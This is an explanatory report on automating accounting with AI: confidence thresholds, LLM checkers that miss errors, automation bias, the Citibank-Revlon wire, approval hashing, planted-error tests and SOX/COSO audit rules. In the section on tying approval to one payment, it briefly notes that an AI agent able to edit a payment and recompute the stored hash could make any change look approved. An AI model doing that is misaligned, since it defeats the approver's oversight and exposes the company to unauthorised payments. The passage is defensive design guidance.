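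A company can set a threshold without perfectly calibrated scores, as long as items with higher scores are right more often. It can measure the error rate in each score band and use that instead of taking the scores at face value. The ranking does have to be reliable, and some models rank their answers less reliably than others. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026), which assigned industry codes to companies, got better high-confidence results from the model Longformer than from RoBERTa. Its most accurate classifiers used GPT-4o mini, which, according to the study, had no built-in way to extract confidence scores. The most accurate model may therefore be a poor choice for auto-commit if the company can't tell which of its answers are doubtful.

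When a model gives no confidence score, other signals can help, such as how much processing it uses on an item. Benchek and colleagues found that a bigger processing budget raised accounting scores overall, but that within a given budget, models did worse on the tasks where they used more of it. Harder tasks probably take more processing. A company could test whether items that take an unusually large amount of processing in its own shadow run are wrong more often and, if so, send such items to a person.

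### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the items the software commits, but it also lowers coverage, which leaves more work for people. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports 73.5% accuracy across all the bank transactions in its test and 90.4% for those with a score of at least 0.8. If the software handled only those transactions, almost one in ten would still be wrong, which is too many for the wholesaler to commit without review. A vendor's "high confidence" label is of little use until the company has measured the error rate among the items that carry it.

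For the wholesaler, the 8,000 high-confidence transactions have an error rate of 1% and the other 2,000 have a rate of 11%. Only the second rate is above the break-even rate, so the wholesaler should review only that group. The reviews cost $3,000 and catch 132 of the group's 220 errors. The 88 missed errors cost $3,520, and the 80 errors in the high-confidence group cost $3,200. The total is $9,720 a month, compared with $12,000 for no review and $19,800 for reviewing everything.

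The wholesaler may be able to lower the total, because some transactions in a group may not be worth reviewing even when the group as a whole is. Suppose that half of the 2,000 low-confidence transactions have an error rate of 4% and the other half 18%. Reviewing the first half costs $1,500 and prevents only $960 of losses. Lowering the threshold to commit those 1,000 automatically would bring the total down to $9,180.

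| Committed automatically | Error rate among them | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $19,800 |
| 8,000 | 1.0% | $9,720 |
| 9,000 | 1.3% | $9,180 |
| All 10,000 | 3.0% | $12,000 |

The best threshold is the point where the next items committed would be wrong at the break-even rate. The average error rate above the threshold doesn't show where that point is. Even if the wholesaler commits everything, the average is 3%, below the break-even rate of 6.25%, but the last 1,000 items have an error rate of 18%.

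The industry-code study shows this difference. With a threshold of 0.85, 96% of Longformer's answers were correct, but it found the right code for only about 30% of companies. With a threshold of 0.60, 91% of its answers were correct and it found the right code for 60% of companies. If each company has one right code, the lower threshold would add about 350 answers per 1,000 companies, about 47 of them wrong. The error rate among the added answers is more than 13%, although the overall error rate rises only from 4% to 9%.

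### Testing the threshold on new data

A company can't use the same sample both to choose a threshold and to prove that the threshold works. Suppose the software has a true error rate of 2% in each of 20 accounts, and accountants check 100 items from each. By luck, two or three of the accounts will show no errors. If the company then commits entries in those accounts automatically and reports an error rate of zero, the true rate in each will still be 2%.

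The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold using one month of the shadow run and test it on the next. If the test fails and the company changes the threshold, it needs a new sample for the next test, because it has now used the second month to make the choice as well.

Selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, has methods to correct for this kind of luck. A company can list ten candidate thresholds in advance and calculate an upper limit on the error rate for each, using checked items that the model wasn't trained on. It allows each limit a 0.5% chance of being too low, instead of 5%, so that the chance of any of the ten being too low is at most 5%. It can then choose the threshold with the most coverage among those whose limit is within the acceptable error rate. To support a 1% error rate, a threshold now needs about 530 checked items with no errors, instead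 of 300.

Conformal prediction instead has the software list all the plausible accounts for each transaction. The method uses a checked sample to determine how long the lists must be to guarantee that they include the right account at least 95% of the time, or at any other rate the company chooses. The company could then commit a transaction automatically whenever its list contains only one account.

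But the 95% is an average over all transactions, not just those with one account on their lists. If the wholesaler has 10,000 transactions, the guarantee allows about 500 lists without the right account. If 5,000 lists contain a single account and all 500 mistakes are among them, 10% of the automatically committed entries would be wrong. To commit entries automatically, a company needs a limit on errors among those entries, which the selective-prediction method provides.

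Both methods assume that future transactions resemble the checked sample, so a company has to keep sampling after it releases the software.

### Using a second model as the checker

A second AI model could review the first one's output for much less than an accountant costs. Companies already use language models to judge other AI systems, but Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge missed most of the problems in the food-ordering agent. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the judge caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the judge flagged none.

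Most of the failures came from how the developers had connected the system. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but it could score conversations only on intent understanding, brand voice, and personalization. It scored 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts as brand voice problems. The final pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed rule.

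A finance department could make the same mistake with a checker that writes "possible duplicate" in a comment field while the payment goes ahead. The checker's warnings need categories that match the errors the company cares about, such as a duplicate, a wrong account or changed bank details, and a serious warning has to stop the payment. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar changes for their own system but haven't tested how many more problems the changes would catch.

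The judge also did worse when it needed information from earlier in a conversation. It sometimes caught a made-up statistic in a single reply, but it rarely caught an item that the agent had wrongly added to the cart. Many accounting errors can also be detected only by looking at earlier records. Two duplicate invoices can each look normal, and a checker will find the problem only if it can search past payments. Fixed rules can do some of this more reliably than a model can, for example by comparing supplier, amount and invoice number.

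The exact figures may not apply to finance. The study covered one agent and one judge, and its test conversations included an unusually large share of difficult cases. Human reviewers also missed some defects, so the judge may have missed more defects than the study counted.

A company can't safely estimate its error rate from the number of warnings either. Zhang and colleagues use a standard correction:

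true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong items that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of correct items that it does not flag. Suppose a checker flags 1% of the wholesaler's entries and has a sensitivity of 20%. If it never flags a correct entry, the true error rate is 5%. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct entries, the formula gives an error rate of zero, because false alarms alone would explain all the flags. If the checker flags nothing, the company can treat that as evidence that the entries are right only if it has already measured the checker's sensitivity.

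In the wholesaler's shadow run, accountants found 36 errors in a sample of 600 transactions. The company can run the checker on the same 600 without giving it the accountants' findings, then count how many of the 36 errors it flags and how many of the 564 correct entries it flags by mistake. If the checker catches 20 of the 36, the company can use it to help decide which items a person should see, but it can't replace the accountants in establishing the error rate because it would miss 16 known errors.

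## Making human approval catch errors

The calculation of the wholesaler's review costs assumes that reviewers catch 60% of miscoded transactions. That rate depends heavily on how the company sets up approval. Clerks have to read an invoice to code it from scratch, but if "packaging expense" is already filled in, they can approve the entry without opening the invoice and be right 97% of the time.

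### Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. For example, a clerk might approve the wrong account because the software suggested it. Automation bias also includes omissions, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), such as paying a duplicate invoice because no warning appeared.

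One of the largest measured effects comes from a radiology experiment summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The researchers had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of 40 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

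Other experiments report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their answer. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. The experts also corrected 29 of their own mistakes by following the AI, so switching to its answer did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make them switch to wrong answers more often, but it made their estimates less accurate.

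Training may reduce the bias without making people better at using good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public on an identification task. The cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, but the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. A finance department needs reviewers who can do both, because rejecting correct entries also introduces errors.

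None of these experiments used invoices or payments, and accountants may do better than the participants did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs, though the radiologists are a clear exception. An approver trying to finish a long queue at month-end also has some of the same incentives as the online workers.

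Errors can also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Checking invoices is a different task, so the effect there may be smaller. But a reviewer who handles 30 transactions an hour will see an error about once an hour if 3% are wrong, and about once in 11 hours if 0.3% are. A more accurate AI model could therefore cause the people who check it to miss a larger share of its errors.

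### Accountants and confidence scores

The closest evidence from finance is a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used AI software supported more clients each week and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. They moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

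Those gains don't measure how many AI mistakes the accountants caught, but the study also looked at how they used the software's confidence scores. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants stepped in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. The researchers are more tentative. In a passage quoted by the trade publication CFO Dive, they write that less experienced accountants "may" rely on the AI when its confidence is low, or may underuse its suggestions.

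Accepting an uncertain suggestion can be right. In the wholesaler's shadow run, 89% of the low-confidence entries were correct, so a reviewer with no other information should accept every one. Experience is valuable if it helps a reviewer recognize the 11% that were wrong.

These results are correlations. Firms chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been better organized. Senior accountants may also work for different clients than junior ones do. The survey's sample is also narrow. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post, notes that almost all respondents used the partner company's software.

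A randomized experiment could separate these explanations, and the researchers planned one. Choi and Xie (2024) registered the whole project as a randomized controlled trial in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*. The version updated in April 2025, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), relies on the partner company's field data and adds an experiment with about 300 accountants, 50 of whom would work with AI and 50 without. The registry contains no results. The researchers have since described a pilot, but their analysis is preliminary.

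Even so, a company should test whether its cheapest reviewers should check uncertain items. Suppose a junior employee catches 30% of the errors in the wholesaler's low-confidence group. Each $1.50 review then prevents only $1.32 of losses (11% × 30% × $40). A senior accountant who costs twice as much but catches 80% would prevent $3.52 of losses per $3.00 review.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

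Adding approvers doesn't help much if they all share the same misunderstanding. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million of interest to Revlon's lenders, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money. Three people had approved the transaction, according to the appeals court's opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

Citibank administered a loan to Revlon and had to rearrange it because a few lenders were moving to a new loan. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders and the principal to a "wash account," which keeps the money inside the bank.

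Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless the user overrode the default. According to Citibank's manual, a user who wanted to keep principal in the bank had to set the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields to the wash account. The employee who entered the transaction set only PRINCIPAL. Park (2022), one of the appeals judges, calls the three fields "cryptically named" in a concurring opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020*.

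Citibank required "six-eye" approval, in which one person entered the transaction, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. The first two worked for a contractor in India, and the third was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The first employee emailed the checker that it would go there. The checker told the manager the same thing, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed."

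Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't give an amount or distinguish interest from principal. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning looked normal, and he clicked "YES." Screenshots taken afterwards listed $894 million under "Amount Paid," but the employee who took them assumed this was the transfer to the wash account.

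The checker found the mistake the next morning during a routine comparison of expected and actual cash movements. He started at about 9:00 and reported the problem at 9:37. The team first blamed the software, and Citibank didn't begin asking the lenders to return the money until about 2:25 that afternoon.

Managers for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten managers, representing 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had good reason to keep it, since they had just been repaid in full on a loan that was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank sued, and in 2021 the trial court let the lenders keep the money under a rule that protects creditors who are mistakenly paid a debt they are owed.

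The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022. Justia's copy of the case docket, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), gives the court's two reasons: the lenders had notice of the mistake, and they weren't yet entitled to repayment. The loan wasn't due until 2023. The case went back to the trial court. Law360's case-tracking page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), lists a December 2022 report that Citibank had settled with all ten managers.

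Citibank's two reviewers didn't provide independent checks, because both shared the first employee's belief about the three boxes and received an email saying the entry was correct. A third reviewer with the same belief would have approved the payment too.

A useful second check would have relied on different information. Revlon had sent enough money to cover the interest, and the notices to lenders mentioned only interest. A simple program could have compared the $7.8 million on those notices with the $901.8 million about to leave the bank. The next morning, after the wires had gone out, the checker made much the same comparison and found the error in less than 40 minutes.

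A person who approves an AI-prepared payment is in a similar position to Citibank's manager, although no AI took part in Citibank's payment. They receive a finished transaction with a plausible description, and the system that made the mistake may also have written the description.

### What an approver needs

The approval screen should make it easy to compare the proposed action with its source documents. For the carton invoice, it could place the supplier's PDF beside the purchase order and the delivery record, with the quantity highlighted on each. Without opening another program, the approver would see that the supplier billed for 400 cartons and the company received 380. The screen should also show the full amount leaving the company and the account receiving it, which Citibank's warning did not do.

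An AI-written explanation is a poor substitute for the documents. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, though they reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may contain unsupported claims. For example, "Coded as packaging because the supplier sells cartons" sounds sensible even if the invoice is for a forklift. A link to the relevant invoice line lets the approver check what was bought.

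If an item needs approval because something about it is unusual, the screen should show what that is. "Bank account changed two days ago" gives the approver something specific to investigate, whereas "risk score 62" doesn't. The company has to use such warnings sparingly, because people often start ignoring a system that gives many false alarms. Approvers may also assume that an item without a warning is safe, so the screen should list which checks the software ran and which it couldn't complete.

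Rejecting or correcting an item should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Finance software often lets a user approve an invoice with one click but requires a new account code and a written reason to change it. A single "send back" button would let the approver stop a doubtful invoice and leave the correction to someone else.

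For a few high-risk decisions, the company can hide the AI's answer until the approver has given their own. For example, the approver might type in the account number the supplier confirmed by phone, and the software would compare it with the number in the payment. *Trusting the Tool* lists this approach among those that reduce overreliance. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, which proposes a review procedure for accountants, doesn't assume that it works as well in accounting. Compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first answer.

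Another option is to hide only the suggestions the AI is unsure about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm overall but more false negatives, where clinicians missed real problems. When the AI is unsure which account an invoice belongs to, a company could reasonably leave the account blank, because someone then has to choose one. Hiding an uncertain fraud warning would be riskier, because the approver might take its absence as a good sign.

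None of this helps if the approver has no time to review the payments. Someone who receives 240 payments at 3 p.m. and has to release them by 4 p.m. has 15 seconds for each. The company can spread approvals over the day or stop reviewing items whose reviews cost more than they save. It should also record how long people spend on each item, because an employee who approves 240 payments in four minutes probably hasn't really reviewed any of them.

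Approvers also need authority to refuse. A junior employee may hesitate to block a payment that a director wants sent today, especially if the employee's bonus depends on clearing the queue. A company can let any approver stop a payment without a manager's consent, and allow the refusal to be overruled only by a second person in writing. If nobody responds, the payment should not be sent.

### Tying approval to one payment

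An approval is useful only if the payment that goes out is the one the person saw. Suppose a manager approves $4,800 for a carton supplier on Monday. On Tuesday, a forged email leads someone to change the supplier's bank details. On Wednesday, the payment software takes the account number from the updated record and sends the money to the fraudster under the manager's approval, which is still valid.

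To prevent this, the software can record the exact supplier, account number, amount, currency and payment date when the manager clicks "approve." It can also compute a hash of those details, a short code that will almost certainly change if any of them does. Just before release, a separate program recomputes the hash from the file about to go to the bank. If the two hashes differ, the approval is void and the payment returns to the queue.

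The separate program has to be outside the AI agent's control. An agent that can edit the payment and recompute the stored hash could make any change look approved.

The same method works for batches. The approval should cover the complete list of payments, so that adding a payment or changing an account number voids the approval. One correction may then delay hundreds of correct payments, so a company may prefer to approve payments individually or let the approver remove a payment and confirm the new total.

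Each approval should also work only once. If the connection to the bank fails, an agent shouldn't be able to retry the payment with the same approval, because the first attempt may already have released the money. Someone first has to check whether the bank received the original payment.

Small changes should void an approval too. If the warehouse reports 20 missing cartons and the amount drops to $4,560, approving the new amount takes a minute. A rule that allowed "minor" changes would need a definition of minor, and a fraudster could exploit it. A change to the account number should always void the approval, because changing one digit can send the money to a different person.

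This control can't correct a misunderstanding. Citibank would still have sent the same $894 million if it had tied its approval to the fields its employees filled in, because nobody had changed those fields. The approval has to cover the resulting list of payments, including amounts and recipients, and the approver has to see that list before approving it.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

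A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers fix. It can't calculate this share from ordinary approval records, which might show that reviewers rejected 40 invoices last month but not how many wrong ones they approved.

The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes. An accountant can take errors from the shadow run, change the names and dates, and mix them with normal work at different times of day and month. Only some should come with an on-screen warning, since reviewers may be good at checking warnings but poor at finding other errors.

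The table gives invented results for 100 planted errors.

| Planted error | Inserted | Fixed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Duplicate invoice, with a warning | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Fewer goods received than billed | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Changed bank details, without a warning | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The overall rate matches the wholesaler's assumption, but it would be badly wrong for changed bank details. With only twenty items in that row, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Even 47% is low enough to justify a better screen or a compulsory phone call. The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors the accountant chose to plant, so the company should use the rate for each type of error in its cost calculations.

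For the wholesaler's 2,000 low-confidence transactions, a review pays for itself only if the detection rate is above 34%, or $1.50 / (11% × $40). If the rate in a test is 20%, the company should improve the reviews or stop paying for them.

Planted errors can also show whether a second approver catches errors that the first one misses. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, 16 of 100 planted errors will get past both. If 35 get through instead, the second person caught only 5 of the 40 that the first one missed. Citibank could have run this kind of test in a copy of Flexcube by entering a transaction with only the PRINCIPAL field set. All three employees would probably have approved it, and the bank would have learned about the misunderstanding without losing money.

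Planting too many errors distorts the result. If the wholesaler handles 40 changes of bank details a month and 0.5% are wrong, a real error appears about once every five months. Two planted errors a month would make errors about ten times as common, which might make reviewers more alert. That would be good for security, but the company can't assume that reviewers will keep catching errors at the measured rate if the tests stop.

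The company also has to make sure that planted errors never take effect. A fixed block should remove every test item after the reviewer's decision and before posting or payment. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of test items. A test payment to an invented supplier is safer than one to a real supplier with a false account number. If the block could fail, the company should run the test in a copy of the system, even though reviewers may behave differently there.

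Reviewers should know that some items are tests, but not which ones. If managers punish every miss, reviewers can protect themselves by sending back anything slightly unusual. The company should also count how many correct items reviewers reject or change, because a reviewer who catches 95% of errors but sends back half of the correct invoices isn't much help.

### What waiting for approval costs

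Items in an approval queue probably spend most of their time waiting, not being read. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) measured the delay for an AI trading agent that one person ran with simulated money. For two and a half weeks, that person had to approve every change the agent's nightly review proposed to its trading rules. The six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours and ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, which included a weekend. Once such changes no longer needed approval, they took effect within about two minutes.

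The agent proposed changes at night, so they usually waited until the next morning for approval. The delay affected changes to trading rules, not individual orders, and Zhang doesn't report the account's return, so the paper doesn't show whether waiting led to worse prices.

Payables also have to wait when the approver is asleep or away, although six decisions by one person aren't enough to predict how long a finance department will take. Waiting costs much less with an invoice than with a share trade, because a share price can move within seconds while the invoice amount stays the same. The wholesaler even gains slightly by paying later, since keeping $4,800 in the bank for another day at 6% interest earns about 79 cents.

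Waiting for approval costs the wholesaler money when it causes a missed deadline. If an invoice enters the queue at 11 a.m. on the last day of its discount period, an 8.8-hour wait takes it past the bank's 4 p.m. cut-off, and the wholesaler loses its $96 discount. Suppose 40 invoices with this discount arrive each month, and 10% miss the cut-off because they are reviewed in order of arrival. The wholesaler loses $384 a month, most of which it could probably save by reviewing the invoices with the nearest deadlines first.

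Ledger entries have a different approval deadline, the monthly close. If 50 invoices worth $4,800 each are still awaiting approval when the month ends, the accounts may leave out $240,000 of costs. An accountant can record one estimate for the whole group and replace it later, so nobody has to rush through 50 approvals on the last evening.

A backup approver is the simplest way to shorten long waits. If the main approver and the backup are each away on 10% of working days, and their absences are unrelated, both will be away on only 1% of days. But at a small company, two colleagues may both take the last week of December off, so the wholesaler should compare their vacation calendars with its payment deadlines before relying on that figure.

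## Meeting internal control and audit requirements

Suppose the wholesaler were a public company and stopped reviewing its 8,000 high-confidence transactions each month. It would save staff time, but its managers would still have to show that its accounts are reliable. US rules require evidence that the company would prevent or catch any error large enough to mislead investors. They don't list which ledger entries need a human approver, but a company that drops human approval has to get that evidence another way.

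### Who sets the requirements

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the requirement. Companies above a certain size also need an outside auditor to test their controls and give an opinion on them. Auditors follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC oversees.

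The SEC has proposed exempting more companies from the auditor's test by raising the size threshold to $2 billion in shares held by outside investors. According to the Center for Audit Quality's newsletter *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), the center's council of audit committee members considers that threshold too broad. Exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls. Private companies have no such duty, but a lender may ask for audited accounts.

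Management must base its assessment on a recognized control framework that went through public comment. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal control, gives COSO's framework and the UK's Turnbull Report as examples. Most companies use COSO's framework.

COSO is a private body, and its guidance isn't law. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) says the February 2026 guidance on generative AI doesn't update COSO's 2013 framework or set required controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) also warns against treating the guidance as a rulebook. But auditors know the guidance, so a company that departs from it should be ready to explain why.

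A material weakness is the most serious finding an auditor can make about a company's controls. It means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. Auditors also consider the total value of the transactions exposed to the problem. The wholesaler's 8,000 unreviewed transactions a month, at an average of $250 each, come to $24 million a year, or 120 times its $200,000 materiality level.

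Under AS 2201, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just because other tests found no misstatements, so a year without known errors is weak evidence that a control works. A company that used Xero's measure of accuracy would have the same problem, because it counts an entry as correct when no user has changed it.

### COSO's example of automatic posting

COSO accepts that some entries can post without individual review. In its example, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only if the match has a confidence score above a validated threshold and triggers no policy exception. All other entries go to a person, along with enough context to judge them. When the company changes the threshold, it must get approval from several people, record the evidence, and check a sample of later entries for accuracy. It must also watch for changes in the model's behavior.

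Both conditions are important because even if a score of 0.99 means the software has found the right invoice, that invoice could belong to a closed month or exceed the $5,000 limit for unreviewed items. A fixed rule can catch either problem without estimating anything.

COSO doesn't specify a confidence score, an acceptable error rate or a sample size, so what counts as "validated" depends on the company's own testing, such as a shadow run that measures errors among entries above the threshold.

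COSO also lists risks and controls for automated transaction processing in general. The table groups the controls under the four risks and adds examples for the wholesaler.

| Risk | Controls COSO suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified transactions | Validated thresholds, manual reconciliations from time to time, tracking of errors and reversals | An accountant redoes one bank reconciliation by hand each quarter |
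| Threshold creep | Locked settings, approval by several people, a register of thresholds | The register shows who lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.93, and on what evidence |
| Conflicting duties | Posting authority set by role, with configuration separate from review | The accountant who samples entries can't change the threshold |
| Undetected exceptions | Review queues with clear context, live dashboards, tracking of how long items wait | The controller, who runs the accounting department, sees that 40 items have waited more than five days |

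The guidance warns only briefly that threshold creep (gradually loosening the threshold without new evidence) leads to "over-automation". A manager who looks only at the average error rate could miss this creep, because the wholesaler's average stays below the break-even rate even if the software commits every transaction. A request to lower the threshold should therefore include the error rate among the additional transactions the software would commit.

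### Relying on AI output or redoing the work

Human approval doesn't necessarily give a company independent evidence that a control works. COSO says a company relies on AI when management uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting based only on the AI's output. COSO doesn't count it as reliance if someone redoes all or a sample of the matches and documents the review.

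Suppose the wholesaler's software matches 500 journal entries a month to contracts and invoices. The controller sees a list of entries marked "matched, 0.97" and clicks "approve" on each. If the software has paired an entry with the wrong contract, the list looks the same and the controller approves it. The click records who accepted the entry, but it isn't evidence that the match is right. To get that evidence, the company has to test the software, as it would if the entries posted automatically.

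An accountant who opens each entry and its supporting document can catch the wrong contract. Checking all 500 entries at five minutes each would take about 42 hours and cost $1,875 a month. The accountant's notes on what they checked then become the main evidence, and COSO says the company may need less evidence about the AI.

COSO expects a company that relies on the AI to meet the usual evidence standards for financial reporting controls. That includes documenting the prompt, configuration and model version, explaining how the company chose its samples, and recording how it resolved exceptions. The company must also keep enough evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked.

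COSO's distinction is less clear when someone checks only a sample. If an accountant redoes 60 of the 500 matches and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 5%, or 25 matches. The company still depends on the AI for the other 440, with the sample as evidence that it usually works, so keeping the fuller record would be safer.

KPMG describes reliance on AI as an emerging topic and notes that COSO doesn't prescribe how to make an AI system reliable. Auditors may therefore disagree about borderline cases. Deloitte advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence, since a company can't recover scores in December that its software discarded in March.

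A company can also use a control that doesn't depend on the AI. AS 2201 doesn't require auditors to test every control if another one already covers the risk precisely enough. For example, the wholesaler's controller could compare each expense account with its budget every month and investigate any difference above $10,000. An error just under this limit every month would total less than $120,000 over the year, below the $200,000 materiality level.

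But errors in two accounts could together exceed $200,000 without either reaching the monthly limit. The comparison would also miss errors if the company based its budget on last year's miscoded figures. This kind of review can support automatic posting, but the company has to work out which errors the review would miss.

### Why auditors can test fixed software with a few items

If a program blocks any invoice more than 2% above its purchase order, an auditor can test it with three invoices that are 1%, exactly 2% and 3% over. If the program handles all three correctly, it should handle the next 5,000 the same way, because it applies the same written condition to each. A clerk might compare the amounts carefully on Monday and skip the check at month-end, so an auditor would need to test many more of the invoices the clerk handled.

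AS 2201 states that an automated control is generally lower risk than one a person performs if the company has effective general controls over its computer systems, including controls over who can access and change programs. The auditor needs less evidence for a lower-risk control, but AS 2201 sets no sample size.

The auditor may not have to repeat the test every year. Under a method called benchmarking, the auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works after confirming that the program hasn't changed and that the general computer controls remain effective.

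A program can produce errors even if its code stays the same. The PCAOB gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. If a rate in the table is wrong, the interest will be wrong too. New kinds of input can also cause errors, such as when a program designed for positive amounts starts receiving credits.

The auditor eventually has to establish a new baseline, but AS 2201 doesn't set a deadline. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) says that three years is generally considered appropriate, and that benchmarking typically isn't available for high-risk areas such as revenue.

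### Probabilistic outputs and vendor updates

This reasoning mostly fails for an AI model that estimates the right account. The model has no written condition that an auditor can check, so a few successful tests are weak evidence that it will handle the next invoice correctly. A model that gets one invoice in five wrong would pass a three-item test about half the time. The auditor needs a statistical sample. For example, 300 items with no errors would support an error rate of at most 1%.

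Settings that make the model give the same answer each time it processes the same invoice are useful for investigating a mistake, but they don't ensure the model is right about an invoice it hasn't seen before.

Benchmarking is harder still because the model may change. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when a change is very unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. Customers usually can't alter a hosted AI model either, but the vendor can replace it at any time. The auditor would need a version number for the model and good reason to believe that the vendor issues a new number with every change.

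Even a fixed model version isn't enough if other inputs change. The company's prompt, the documents the model retrieves and the corrections it learns from can all affect its answers, much as the rate table affects the interest calculation.

Repeating the full test after every change would be expensive. The wholesaler's 300-item test costs $2,250, so testing monthly would cost $27,000 a year, compared with $750 a year if the baseline lasted three years. The wholesaler could instead run the new version on the 300 items that accountants have already coded and check only the answers that changed. If 12 changed, two accountants could recheck them for $90. This would reveal new mistakes on those items, but the wholesaler would still need to sample recent transactions to find mistakes on kinds of items the test doesn't include.

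The fixed rules around the model can still qualify for benchmarking. Suppose a separate program posts an entry only if the model's score is above 0.95, the amount is below $5,000, the month is open and the supplier is already on file. For each condition, an auditor can submit one entry that fails it, and then submit one entry that meets all four. If the program doesn't change, it should keep making the same checks.

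However, benchmarking those rules doesn't show whether the model's confidence scores are still reliable. If a vendor update makes the model overconfident, the program will still follow its rule and let through entries that score above 0.95, but more of those entries will be wrong. The company can use benchmarking for the rules, but it also needs to check a sample of the model's entries regularly.

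AI can be part of an effective control without being perfect. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it doesn't work every time, and COSO suggests that companies may increasingly set acceptable ranges for several measures instead of using a single pass-or-fail test. Deloitte recommends monitoring transaction volumes, transaction sizes and how often people override the AI. Overrides can fall because the model has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking its work, so a drop is easy to misread.

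#### Updates near year-end

The auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a specific date, usually the last day of the financial year. If the vendor replaces the model on December 10, the new version will have processed nearly 7,000 of the wholesaler's transactions by December 31. That is plenty for a sample, but the new version won't yet have completed a month-end close.

The auditor may also need evidence about the old version. AS 2201 allows auditors to give an opinion on internal control without testing a replaced control if the new one has run long enough to test. But the old model coded most of the year's entries, so its reliability may still affect how much the auditor needs to check the accounts themselves. A company that can postpone updates should avoid installing them late in the year. If it can't postpone an update, it could have people review the entries until it has tested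 the new model.

#### The vendor's own audit report

When a vendor's service is part of a company's accounting system, the company's auditor has to consider the vendor's controls too. Many vendors provide a report on those controls from their own auditor. Under AS 2201, that report must include tests of the controls in operation, not just a description of them, to count as evidence that they worked.

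The report also has to cover the right period and the right risk. If the period it covers ends in September, it provides no evidence about a model the vendor released in November. A report might also show that only authorized engineers can change the software but not measure how often the AI chooses the wrong account. The company can fill that gap by rechecking some of the items the vendor processed. AS 2201 lets the auditor test these checks and use them as evidence, so the wholesaler's monthly sample could serve both the company's own review and the audit.

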